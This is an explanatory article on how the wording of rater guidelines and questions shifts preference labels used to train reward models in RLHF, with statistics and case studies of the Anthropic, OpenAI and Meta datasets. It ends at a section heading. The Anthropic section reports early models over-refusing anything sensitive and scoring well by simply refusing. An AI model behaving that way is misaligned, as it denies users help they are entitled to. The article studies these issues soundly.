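# How the Wording of Annotation Guidelines and Rating Questions Changes Preference Labels

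## What raters are given and how their answers train a model

A preference label records one person's judgment that one AI response is better than another. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect thousands of these labels and use them to teach a model which kinds of answers people want. Most of the people who supply the labels, called raters or annotators, are paid. They read a guideline, compare two responses, and answer a question such as which one is more helpful. Their answers should depend mainly on the responses, but they also depend on how the guideline and question are worded. Survey researchers have studied these wording effects for decades, while machine-learning researchers began much later.

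Developers can often do without human judgments when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has tests. They need preference labels for qualities a program can't check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a story is good. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write responses that this separate model scores highly.

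Outsiders rarely see the instructions given to raters for a commercial chatbot. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from research datasets.

### From one comparison to a trained model

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One participant had asked when to set aside time for a presentation due the next afternoon. Response A proposed two working sessions that day and a run-through in the evening, gave no clock times, and ended by asking for the current time and the exact deadline. Response B used a stored note that the user works best around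 noon, and put the first session at 12:00 and the second at 4:30. The instruction was to "judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user". The five possible answers ranged from "A much better" through "About the same" to "B much better". The participant chose "A much better" and gave no reason.

That choice is the whole label. Perhaps A seemed more thorough, or perhaps the remark about noon was unwelcome; the data cannot settle it.

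Developers usually discard some of even this limited information. Rating scales often have five or eight points, but according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal, chosen or rejected, before training. If several people rate the same pair, developers also have to merge their answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five ratings per pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three ratings closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. For example, given ratings of −3, −2, −2 and 1, they would drop the 1, average the rest to get −2.33, and record −2. They did not train on pairs whose rounded average was zero.

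The next step produces the reward model. This is typically a language model with its last stage altered so that it outputs a single number for a response instead of more text. Write r(A) for the number it gives response A. The standard link between these scores and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

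If responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability is about 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

For each labelled pair, the formula gives the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice, and training adjusts the reward model to raise these probabilities across the dataset as a whole. It does this by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), a loss that is largest for confident mistakes. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Trained on the presentation example, a standard reward model would raise r(A) relative to r(B). Because it computes scores from the text,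 the scores of similar responses to similar requests would tend to move too.

The language model is trained next. It writes several responses to a prompt (four in Wang and colleagues' work), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Raters take no part in this stage. If the wording of an instruction has shifted the scores, the language model trains toward the shifted scores.

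### A formula with no term for the question

The score r depends on the prompt and the response. The formula has no term for the question that the rater answered.

Suppose 75% of raters pick A when asked which response is more helpful, and 60% pick A when asked which one they would rather receive. The Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by 1.10 when fitted to the first set of answers and by 0.41 when fitted to the second. If a developer pools equal numbers of both, A's share is 67.5% and the gap is 0.73, which matches neither question. The developer could not tell from the fitted scores that raters had answered two different questions. In *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists the interface and the framing of the comparison among the many things that a reward model compresses into one number.

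### The parts of the annotation instrument

The annotation instrument is everything a rater sees and answers. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) use the term in *Annotation Sensitivity*, an experiment on labelling hate speech in tweets. Instruments vary in length. Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) is about a page long, while the HelpSteer3 guideline takes several pages and describes every point on five separate five-point scales. The guideline in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), written for people comparing long AI-written research reports, falls between the two in length.

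| Part | Example | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Rating question or request | "Rate on the slider which response is more helpful" | Lambert |
| Definition of the criterion | "Helpful" means whatever the rater personally finds more useful | Lambert |
| Order of priorities | Overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity | Wang and colleagues |
| Worked example | Naming the right winner of Euro 2024 with the wrong date and city beats naming the wrong winner with both correct | Wang and colleagues |
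| Response options | Two buttons, one for each report, and no tie | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
| Rule for ties | Slightly prefer the shorter response | Wang and colleagues |
| Information about who wrote the text | Model names removed from the display | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
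| Screen layout | Questions about hate speech and offensive language on one screen or on two | Kern and colleagues |

The instructions and answer options can change the label a rater gives when two responses seem equally good. In the memory study, the rater can answer "About the same". Lambert's slider runs from 1 to 8, so the rater must pick 4 or 5 and lean one way almost at random. Under the HelpSteer3 rule, the rater records a slight preference for the shorter response.

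The layout of a rating task also affects the labels. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts of the same task, with identical tweets and definitions. The share of labels marking a tweet as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the layouts.

### Framing effects and changed questions

A framing effect is a change in people's answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Kern and colleagues borrow a classic example from survey research. One version of a question is whether the government should *forbid* cigarette advertisements on television, and the other is whether it should *allow* them. The two versions produce different results, even though anyone who would forbid the advertisements should also refuse to allow them.

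*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) showed annotators one answer by an AI and one by a real user of a discussion platform. They had to pick the answer that looked more like a real user's and, separately, the one they would prefer to like or endorse. A person can pick different answers without contradiction because the two questions concern different constructs (the qualities that labels are meant to measure).

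"Instruction effect" is the broader term for any change in labels that a change in instructions causes, whether or not anybody has made a mistake. Many real cases fall between the cigarette advertisements and the discussion platform. For example, some raters will treat "which response is better?" as the same question as "which response is more helpful?" and others won't. Whether a resulting shift in labels counts as bias depends on what the designers set out to measure.

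Annotators can also interpret the same wording differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF data may not reflect genuine preferences, points out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as actionable. Each could apply their own interpretation perfectly consistently.

### Agreement between raters

The standard check on labels is inter-annotator agreement: several people rate the same items, and the researchers count how often they match. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who answer at random will also match some of the time. Kappa statistics correct for this:

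κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs, each picks A 60 times, and they match on 76 pairs. By chance, they would both pick A on 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6) and both pick B on 16% (0.4 × 0.4), for an expected agreement of 52%. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5, which means the raters achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, Fleiss' kappa allows more, and Krippendorff's alpha is a related statistic that can also be used when some ratings are missing.

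Correcting for chance agreement gives misleading results when nearly every item gets the same answer. On one check in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how AI systems use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. They gave one answer so often that the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010 despite their near-total agreement.

High values also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. They attribute this partly to their filtering, which removed outlying ratings and the most disputed pairs. In *Reward Lightning* (2026), five annotators reached 0.68 on pairs of videos after a pilot round in which they discussed their disagreements to set common standards.

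Agreement between raters cannot show that a wording is harmless, because all the raters read the same words. If a question tilts everyone toward the longer response, agreement may well rise. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets under twelve task designs. Median kappa was 0.91 within a design and 0.76 across designs, a drop that repeating one design would not have revealed. The two figures use different kappas, and the annotators were models, so the size of the drop may not carry over to human raters.

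### Why wording can matter: constructed preferences

Many psychologists doubt that people usually answer questions by consulting a settled opinion and reporting it. If raters did this, wording would have little effect on their answers. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by Slovic, describes preferences as often constructed when people are asked about them, not merely revealed. Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher value when they have to put a number on each. These reversals violate procedure invariance, the assumption in theories of rational choice that equivalent ways of asking yield the same ordering.

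A rater comparing the two plans for the presentation probably has no view about them beforehand and has to form one from whatever stands out. Plan A covers more, while plan B gives clock times and mentions a personal habit. Asking which plan is more helpful may draw the rater's attention to the clock times, while asking which one they would like to receive may draw it to the habit. The answers to the two questions could differ and both be sincere.

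Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway. In PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which seems to reflect no opinion. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. This looks more like a constructed preference, because the reply can be seen as either balanced or evasive. The researchers classed 25 of 44 such cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had picked these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the counts don't show how common either is among ratings in general.

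The memory study is a less selective check, though a small one. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, under the same instructions and without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better". Close calls are less stable even when the wording stays fixed, and a change of wording can presumably affect them most.

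Ghafouri and colleagues accept, however, that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The Bradley–Terry model can also account for much of raters' ordinary inconsistency. Someone who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which the model represents as a score gap of 1.10. Random inconsistency averages out as labels accumulate, but if a wording pushes most raters the same way, collecting more labels with it only makes the estimate of the shifted score more precise.

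## How the effect of an instruction is measured

Researchers can test whether a wording changes labels by randomly assigning raters to one of two wordings, giving both groups the same items, and comparing the results. Kern and colleagues used this method to compare five screen layouts. Random assignment matters because some raters are much stricter than others. If a contractor's staff read one wording and university students read the other, nobody could tell whether a difference in labels came from the wording or the raters.

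Researchers usually start by comparing how often raters choose a given kind of response under each wording. For example, raters might pick the longer response 60% of the time under one wording and 66% under another. The rate has to refer to a property of the responses, such as their length or the model that wrote them, because their positions on the screen are arbitrary. A change in wording can affect labels without changing this rate. A new question could move ten pairs toward the longer response and ten others toward the shorter one, so researchers also compare the labels pair by pair. Agreement between raters can also change while the rate stays the same, for instance if a clearer definition leads them to choose the same response more often.

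*The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) sets out what an experiment needs besides random assignment. Participants must not affect one another, which fails if raters in the two groups swap tips. All participants must also finish. If a long guideline makes impatient raters quit, those who remain will be more patient than the raters in the other group. Finally, each participant must receive the assigned treatment, but some raters will skim or skip their instructions. The experiment then measures the effect of showing people an instruction, which may be smaller than the effect of reading it. List says that researchers usually care less about this effect of assignment, but it may be more useful to a developer choosing a guideline, since the developer controls only what raters see.

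### Showing each rater both wordings

Researchers can instead have every rater answer under both wordings and compare each rater's two answers. A strict rater is strict both times, so strictness cancels out. Researchers can also see how many raters changed their answers and in which direction, whereas comparing two separate groups shows only the difference between their averages.

List names three extra assumptions that this design needs. Every rater must complete both conditions, answers must not drift for reasons unrelated to the wording, and the effect of the earlier condition must have worn off before the later one begins. The third assumption is a serious problem for instructions, because raters can't be made to forget a definition they have read.

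Researchers can reverse the order of the two wordings for half the raters, which cancels fatigue and practice if these affect both orders equally. It doesn't cancel the effect of remembering the first wording if that happens in only one order. Suppose a strict definition of hate speech lowers the share of tweets that raters call hateful from 40% to 30%, and people who have read it go on applying it. Raters who get the bare question first will give 40% and then 30%. Raters who get the definition first will give 30% both times. Averaged over the two orders, the bare question yields 35% and the definition 30%, so the estimated effect is 5 points, half the true one. Comparing only the first-round answers gives the correct 10 points, because each group has seen only one wording by then.

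Raters who see the same items twice may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them. To avoid this, a researcher can give each rater half the items under one wording and half under the other, and swap the halves for other raters. But raters who see both wordings may still guess that the study is about the difference between them. List reports that participants who can compare conditions generally behave more rationally, and follow social norms more closely, than participants who see only one.

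### Raters who change over time

People also label differently as they work, even when the instructions stay the same. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators worked through batches of tweets. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 by the sixth batch, and all three annotators gave longer runs of the same label. The times looked nearly identical for tweets the annotators fully agreed on and tweets they fully disagreed on, so speeding up doesn't necessarily mean they became careless.

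Neighbouring items can also affect an item's rating. One annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones.

Comparing labels from before and after a guideline revision is weak evidence of the revision's effect, because an annotator's labels can shift between batches even when the guideline stays the same. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged uses of antithesis in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. One of them gave that label to 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. If the researchers had reworded the guideline between the two batches, they could easily have credited the new wording with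 the increase.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labels may drift as raters under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points. The overall rate of choosing that response then rises by 3 points (0.2 × 15).

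They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on preference raters. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Still, a 3-point drift could hide a small wording effect or be mistaken for one. Running both wordings at the same time, and randomly splitting the raters within each team and shift between them, protects against this because both groups work under the same conditions.

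### Why 9,000 labels can be worth 2,600

Suppose an experiment has 180 raters per wording, and each labels the same 50 items. That gives 9,000 labels per wording, but they aren't 9,000 independent pieces of evidence. If a rater tends to favour longer responses, all 50 of that rater's labels lean the same way. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels per rater, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between raters. If ρ is 0, raters have no general leanings and each label counts in full. If ρ is 1, each rater gives the same answer every time, so 50 labels from one person give no more information than one.

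Even a ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, which reduces 9,000 labels to about 2,600 effective labels. When the labels split close to 50–50, the standard error of the difference between two wordings is about √(2 × 0.25/n), where n is the number of labels per wording. That is about 0.7 percentage points for 9,000 labels and 1.4 for 2,600.

The correction can change the conclusion. Suppose the wordings differ by 2 points. If a researcher treats the labels as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, which looks like a real effect. After the correction, it runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect.

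Recruiting more raters helps much more than asking the same raters for more labels. These figures all assume ρ = 0.05:

| Raters per wording | Items per rater | Labels per wording | Effective labels | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 50 | 9,000 | 2,600 | 1.4 points |
| 180 | 500 | 90,000 | 3,500 | 1.2 points |
| 360 | 25 | 9,000 | 4,100 | 1.1 points |
| 900 | 10 | 9,000 | 6,200 | 0.9 points |

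Having each rater use both wordings removes most of the increase in standard error, because each rater's general leanings cancel out in the comparison. With 180 raters each giving 50 labels under each wording, the standard error would return to about 0.7 points, provided that the wording affects everyone about equally and that using one wording doesn't change how raters label under the other.

Comparisons of single items are far noisier. In the original example, each item has 180 labels per wording, which gives the comparison a standard error of about 5 points. Among 50 items, two or three would look significant at the 5% level by chance. However many people label these 50 items, the results may not hold for others.

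The same formula applies to raters who share an employer or a schedule. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters who give one label each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 labels provide about as much information as 48 independent labels. As they acknowledge, nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters, and the true figure could be much lower. The full design effect would apply to an experiment that gave everyone in a group the same wording, but splitting each group between the wordings would avoid most of it.

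### Similar requests, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues draw strong conclusions about wording and RLHF data, but their main analyses reuse ratings that other researchers collected and don't compare randomly assigned wordings. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored 150 requests to an AI assistant for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Everyone answered the same question, and the requests appeared in random order. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find seven pairs of similar requests, and one researcher judged that three of the pairs were the same request in different words.

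| Subject of the pair | Mean harm score, version A | Mean harm score, version B | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Only the reactor pair shows a sizeable shift in one direction, and one rater gave its two requests 100 and 0. On the security pair, more than a fifth of raters scored the two versions very differently, but the averages are about a point apart. Either wording effects that push people in opposite directions or ordinary noise could produce this pattern. Nobody scored the same version twice, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

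The requests may not be equivalent either. One reactor request is about rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other about maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each seed request, from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two from each set, so some similar pairs may differ in harm by design.

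The bigger limitation for studying instructions is that the rating question never changed. The analysis covers how people react to a reworded item, so it can't show how they would react to a reworded question or guideline.

### Where the 18.6% comes from

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance expected from random sets of the same rater's scores. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency, so their measure has little to do with wording.

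But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. One rater might score five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from harmless to dangerous, while another scores them 80, 80, 85, 90 and 90. The variances are 1,000 and 25. If random sets of either rater's scores have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are 1 and 0.025, and the rater who distinguishes more between the requests counts as less consistent. This might also help explain why the "consistent" half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, since a rater who puts a whole theme near the top of the scale leaves little room for variation.

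To count the flips, Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio. They repeatedly drew five raters from each half and from the whole group, and took the majority view of whether each request was harmful, with a cut-off at 50. According to their appendix, 17 of the 150 classifications (11.3%) changed when they removed the less consistent half, and 11 changed when they removed the more consistent half. The figure in the abstract seems to add the two, which gives 28, or 18.7%.

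Some of these would probably flip under any split. Li and colleagues aimed to draw nearly two-thirds of their requests from the middle of the harm range, where five people can easily divide three to two either way. The number of flips between two random halves of the raters would be a useful comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters in this way would improve a reward model.

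### A wording survey with 15 participants

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small wording survey. Fifteen participants scored two pairs of harm requests and 15 items in the style of PRISM, the chatbot-rating dataset. In the appendix's example of a harm pair, the request changed while the question stayed the same: "Would an accurate and helpful response be harmful in the real world?" In the PRISM-style example, the text stayed the same and the question changed from how much participants "like this answer" to how much they "prefer this response". The PRISM-style comparison is the one relevant to instruction effects, but the paper gives wording results only for the harm pairs.

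On those, the average shift was 17.7 points, and one of the two pairs reached statistical significance (p = 0.025). With 15 people, a p-value of 0.025 implies a 95% confidence interval from about a seventh of the observed shift to nearly twice it, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. The pair that missed significance isn't informative either, because a study of this size would fail to detect an effect of half a standard deviation more than half the time.

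The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. About 13% of participants, presumably two people, shifted by 15 points or more on at least one pair. Even if the other 13 had all moved by 10 points in the same direction on both pairs, those two would have had to move by about 68 points on average for the overall shift to reach 17.7. The survey gives some reason to run a larger experiment on harm requests, but it provides no estimate of the effect of rewording a rating question.

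### Checking raters against themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues' proposals for future datasets are more useful. They suggest testing whether raters answer consistently when they see an item again later, see it reworded, see the two responses in the opposite order, or judge related items. On a 100-point scale, they would count scores within about 15 points of each other as consistent.

The cheapest consistency check repeats 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. At 50 cents a label, a 5% repeat adds $250 to a $5,000 job. A more thorough check also gives different raters alternative wordings for 10–15% of items. For research datasets, the recommendation is to have the same people rate both wordings in sessions days apart, and to interview some of them about how they understood the criteria. The interviews are included because a rater who consistently interprets "helpful"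 in an unusual way would pass every consistency check.

To interpret how raters' answers change after a rewording, it is essential to know how often they change when the wording stays the same. The two annotators in the antithesis study each unknowingly relabelled 80 items under unchanged wording and kept 61 and 67 of their labels, which means they changed 24% and 16% of their answers. If a rater changes a quarter of their answers after a rewording, that may be no more than usual. A higher rate of change than in the unchanged repeats, or a shift mostly in one direction, would be evidence of a wording effect. The less stable annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like noise.

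Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that their raters were inattentive by noting that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks. Li and colleagues excluded eight of their 108 participants for failing one. But the harm ratings included only three such checks, and the task took a median of 65 minutes, so someone could pass all three and still lose focus elsewhere.

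In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants score up to four opening replies together, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that showed no numbers. They accept that this scale adds some noise to each person's ratings. The ratings may also be inconsistent because a reply's score can depend on the replies shown with it. The same rater, answering the same question, might give a polite greeting 50 next to three better replies and 100 next to three worse ones.

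A wording check also requires someone to decide beforehand that two versions ask the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues sensibly reject pairing "accurate" with "accurate and complete", because the second adds a criterion. They accept pairing a request to rate a prompt's harmfulness with the question "How dangerous is this prompt?", but a prompt can be harmful without being especially dangerous, such as a request for help spreading a false rumour about a neighbour. A rater who scored that prompt high for harm and low for danger would fail the check even though both answers were reasonable.

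## Asking which response is more helpful, less harmful or simply better

Most rating questions name a criterion, such as helpfulness or harm. Replacing one criterion with another changes more labels when the two conflict more often.

Suppose a user with a blocked drain asks for the strongest thing to pour down it. Response A explains how to use concentrated acid and hardly mentions the dangers. Response B suggests trying a plunger and then calling a plumber. A rater might find A more helpful and B safer. A simple model of the choice is:

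log-odds of choosing A = aΔh + bΔs

Δh is how much more helpful A seems than B, and Δs is how much safer A seems than B, which is negative here. The weights a and b are how much each quality counts, and they depend partly on the rating question. The log-odds is ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of choosing A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equals the score gap r(A) − r(B).

Suppose response A is more helpful but less safe than response B, with Δh = 2 and Δs = −1.5. If raters asked for the more helpful response use weights of 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, the log-odds of choosing A is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, which gives A an 85% chance of being chosen. If raters asked for the safer response use weights of 0.2 and 1.5, the log-odds is 0.4 − 2.25 = −1.85, and A's chance is 14%. In this invented example, changing the question reverses the likely label even though raters' opinions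 of both responses stay the same.

With these two responses, most raters pick A if a is more than three-quarters of b. If A were both more helpful and safer, most raters would pick it whatever the weights, as long as both were positive. The criterion therefore matters most for requests where helping the user could cause harm. Asking only which response is "better" leaves each rater to choose the weights.

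### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for ordinary assistance and chose the "more helpful and honest" response. In the red-team task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the "more harmful" response. For training, the less harmful response counted as the preferred one.

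Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but they gave some advice for the helpfulness task. They told workers not to reward made-up facts and said the assistant should politely refuse requests for help with something highly inappropriate. A worker who followed this advice would give safety some weight even when choosing the "more helpful" response.

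The two sets of labels conflicted so much that reward models trained mainly on one predicted the other much worse than chance. This makes sense because in a red-team conversation, the response that does what the user wants is often the harmful one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question, though, because workers also wrote different requests in the two tasks.

The red-team question also limited what a model could learn. Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this partly to their data. Because workers kept choosing the more harmful response, conversations grew more harmful, and the labels contained few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request. A model could score very well just by refusing. The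 researchers would have preferred a model that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps tried to talk the user out of it.

They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask workers for the best response in future. That may not be simple either. In early versions of the task, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful response, and some found this confusing and made errors. (A later section compares picking the better response with picking the worse one.)

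Later descriptions can hide such details. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used the same data, workers labelled the response they deemed "more helpful or harmless, depending on the task at hand". Someone who read only that sentence would probably conclude that red-team workers had picked the less harmful response. Researchers still use the labels. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared training algorithms on the helpfulness data.

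### Different priorities in training and evaluation

To develop InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). While they labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

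The researchers explain that they "really care about" truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for these qualities required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. For example, a model that learns to refuse some requests might start refusing innocent ones, and different applications carry different risks.

The evaluation guideline has an exception to its ranking. Raters should choose the more helpful output if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. The weighted model can't express this rule with a single pair of weights, because the trade-off changes with the task and the size of each difference. In the drain example, A is much more helpful but also considerably more dangerous, so the exception wouldn't apply and B should win, whereas A could well have won under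 the training priorities.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. They were following the priorities set for the final evaluations, and an instruction to put helpfulness first could have produced a different figure. The guideline excerpts printed in the paper also come from the final evaluations, so they are not the instructions that raters followed when labeling the training data.

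OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", because this took too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content. These were presumably easier to answer, but missed harms that none of them covered.

The contractors seem to have found their instructions clear, since all 19 who answered a survey agreed that they knew what they were supposed to do. Even so, the training raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

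### Meta's separate questions

Meta had raters judge helpfulness and safety separately when it collected over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbot. According to *Llama 2* (2023), raters wrote a prompt and chose between two responses based on one of the two criteria. Helpfulness meant fulfilling the user's request and providing the requested information. Safety meant whether a response was unsafe under Meta's guidelines. Instructions for making a bomb could be both helpful and unsafe, and because each criterion had its own guidelines, raters didn't have to decide which mattered more.

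Raters in the safety task also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the pairs only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta excluded pairs in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it assumed that people would prefer the safer response. Excluding these pairs makes the labels more consistent, but it also removes any evidence that raters sometimes disagreed with that assumption.

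Meta trained one reward model for each criterion and tested both on new labels of each kind:

| Reward model | Helpfulness labels predicted correctly | Safety labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Each model did best on its own criterion, but the helpfulness model predicted safety labels almost as well as the safety model did. This looks quite different from Anthropic's experience. One reason is that Meta included some safety data in the helpfulness model's training. Another is that 82% of the safety pairs contained two safe responses or two unsafe ones, so raters' choices could depend more on other qualities. The table is therefore weak evidence of how differently raters would answer the two questions for the same pair.

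One of Meta's comparisons shows the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's data. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model, correctly predicted 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels but only 34.2% of its harmlessness labels, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Meta still had to combine its two scores to train the chatbot. It used the safety score if the prompt might elicit an unsafe response or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On the safety test set, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. Engineers therefore decided how to trade off helpfulness and safety, and they could change the threshold without collecting new labels. If Meta had asked only which response was better, raters would have made that trade-off themselves in each label.

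### What raters do when criteria conflict

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude raters have in deciding which response is better. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. One reply urges the user to see a doctor and mentions a possible brain tumour, while another promises that the user is healthy and recommends rest. A rater who cares most about referring people to experts will favour the first, and one who cares most about reducing anxiety may favour the second. Either rater could defend the choice as helpful.

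They compare raters with judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. But judges work within a system of precedent and review. Nobody can tell from a preference label which principle the rater favored, and training can lead a model to repeat the rater's decision in millions of conversations.

Pooling labels can hide disagreement between raters. In the weighted model, suppose half of the raters use the weights 1 and 0.2 on the drain example, and the other half use 0.2 and 1.5. A's overall share is then 49%. A reward model fitted to these labels would give the two responses nearly equal scores, even though most raters had a clear favourite. A's share would be about the same if everyone thought the responses were about equally good. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need repeated labels from the same people, or their reasons.

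Buyl and colleagues looked for such priorities in Anthropic's data and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset. They took a set of principles, determined which response each one favoured, and compared the results with the labels. They concluded that raters had too much discretion and frequently used it arbitrarily, going against the principles for no apparent reason. Reward models trained on the labels could closely reproduce the human priorities, but language models trained with RLHF did not necessarily learn them.

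"Arbitrarily" may be too strong for Anthropic's data. Anthropic gave its raters a question and some advice but deliberately left the meaning of harm to them. A label that goes against the researchers' principles could reflect carelessness or a quality that the principles leave out. Buyl and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that labels contain priorities nobody wrote down. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) likewise concludes from their results that if raters repeatedly favour helpfulness over a competing principle, helpfulness has the higher priority in practice, whatever the official list implies.

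Bai and colleagues hoped that letting many workers use their own intuitions would produce more diverse data and draw on the wisdom of the crowd. But the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of labels, compared with about 50% for random answers. OpenAI's raters agreed more often with one another, but OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers, so the longer guideline doesn't fully explain the higher agreement.

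### An audit of the harmlessness labels

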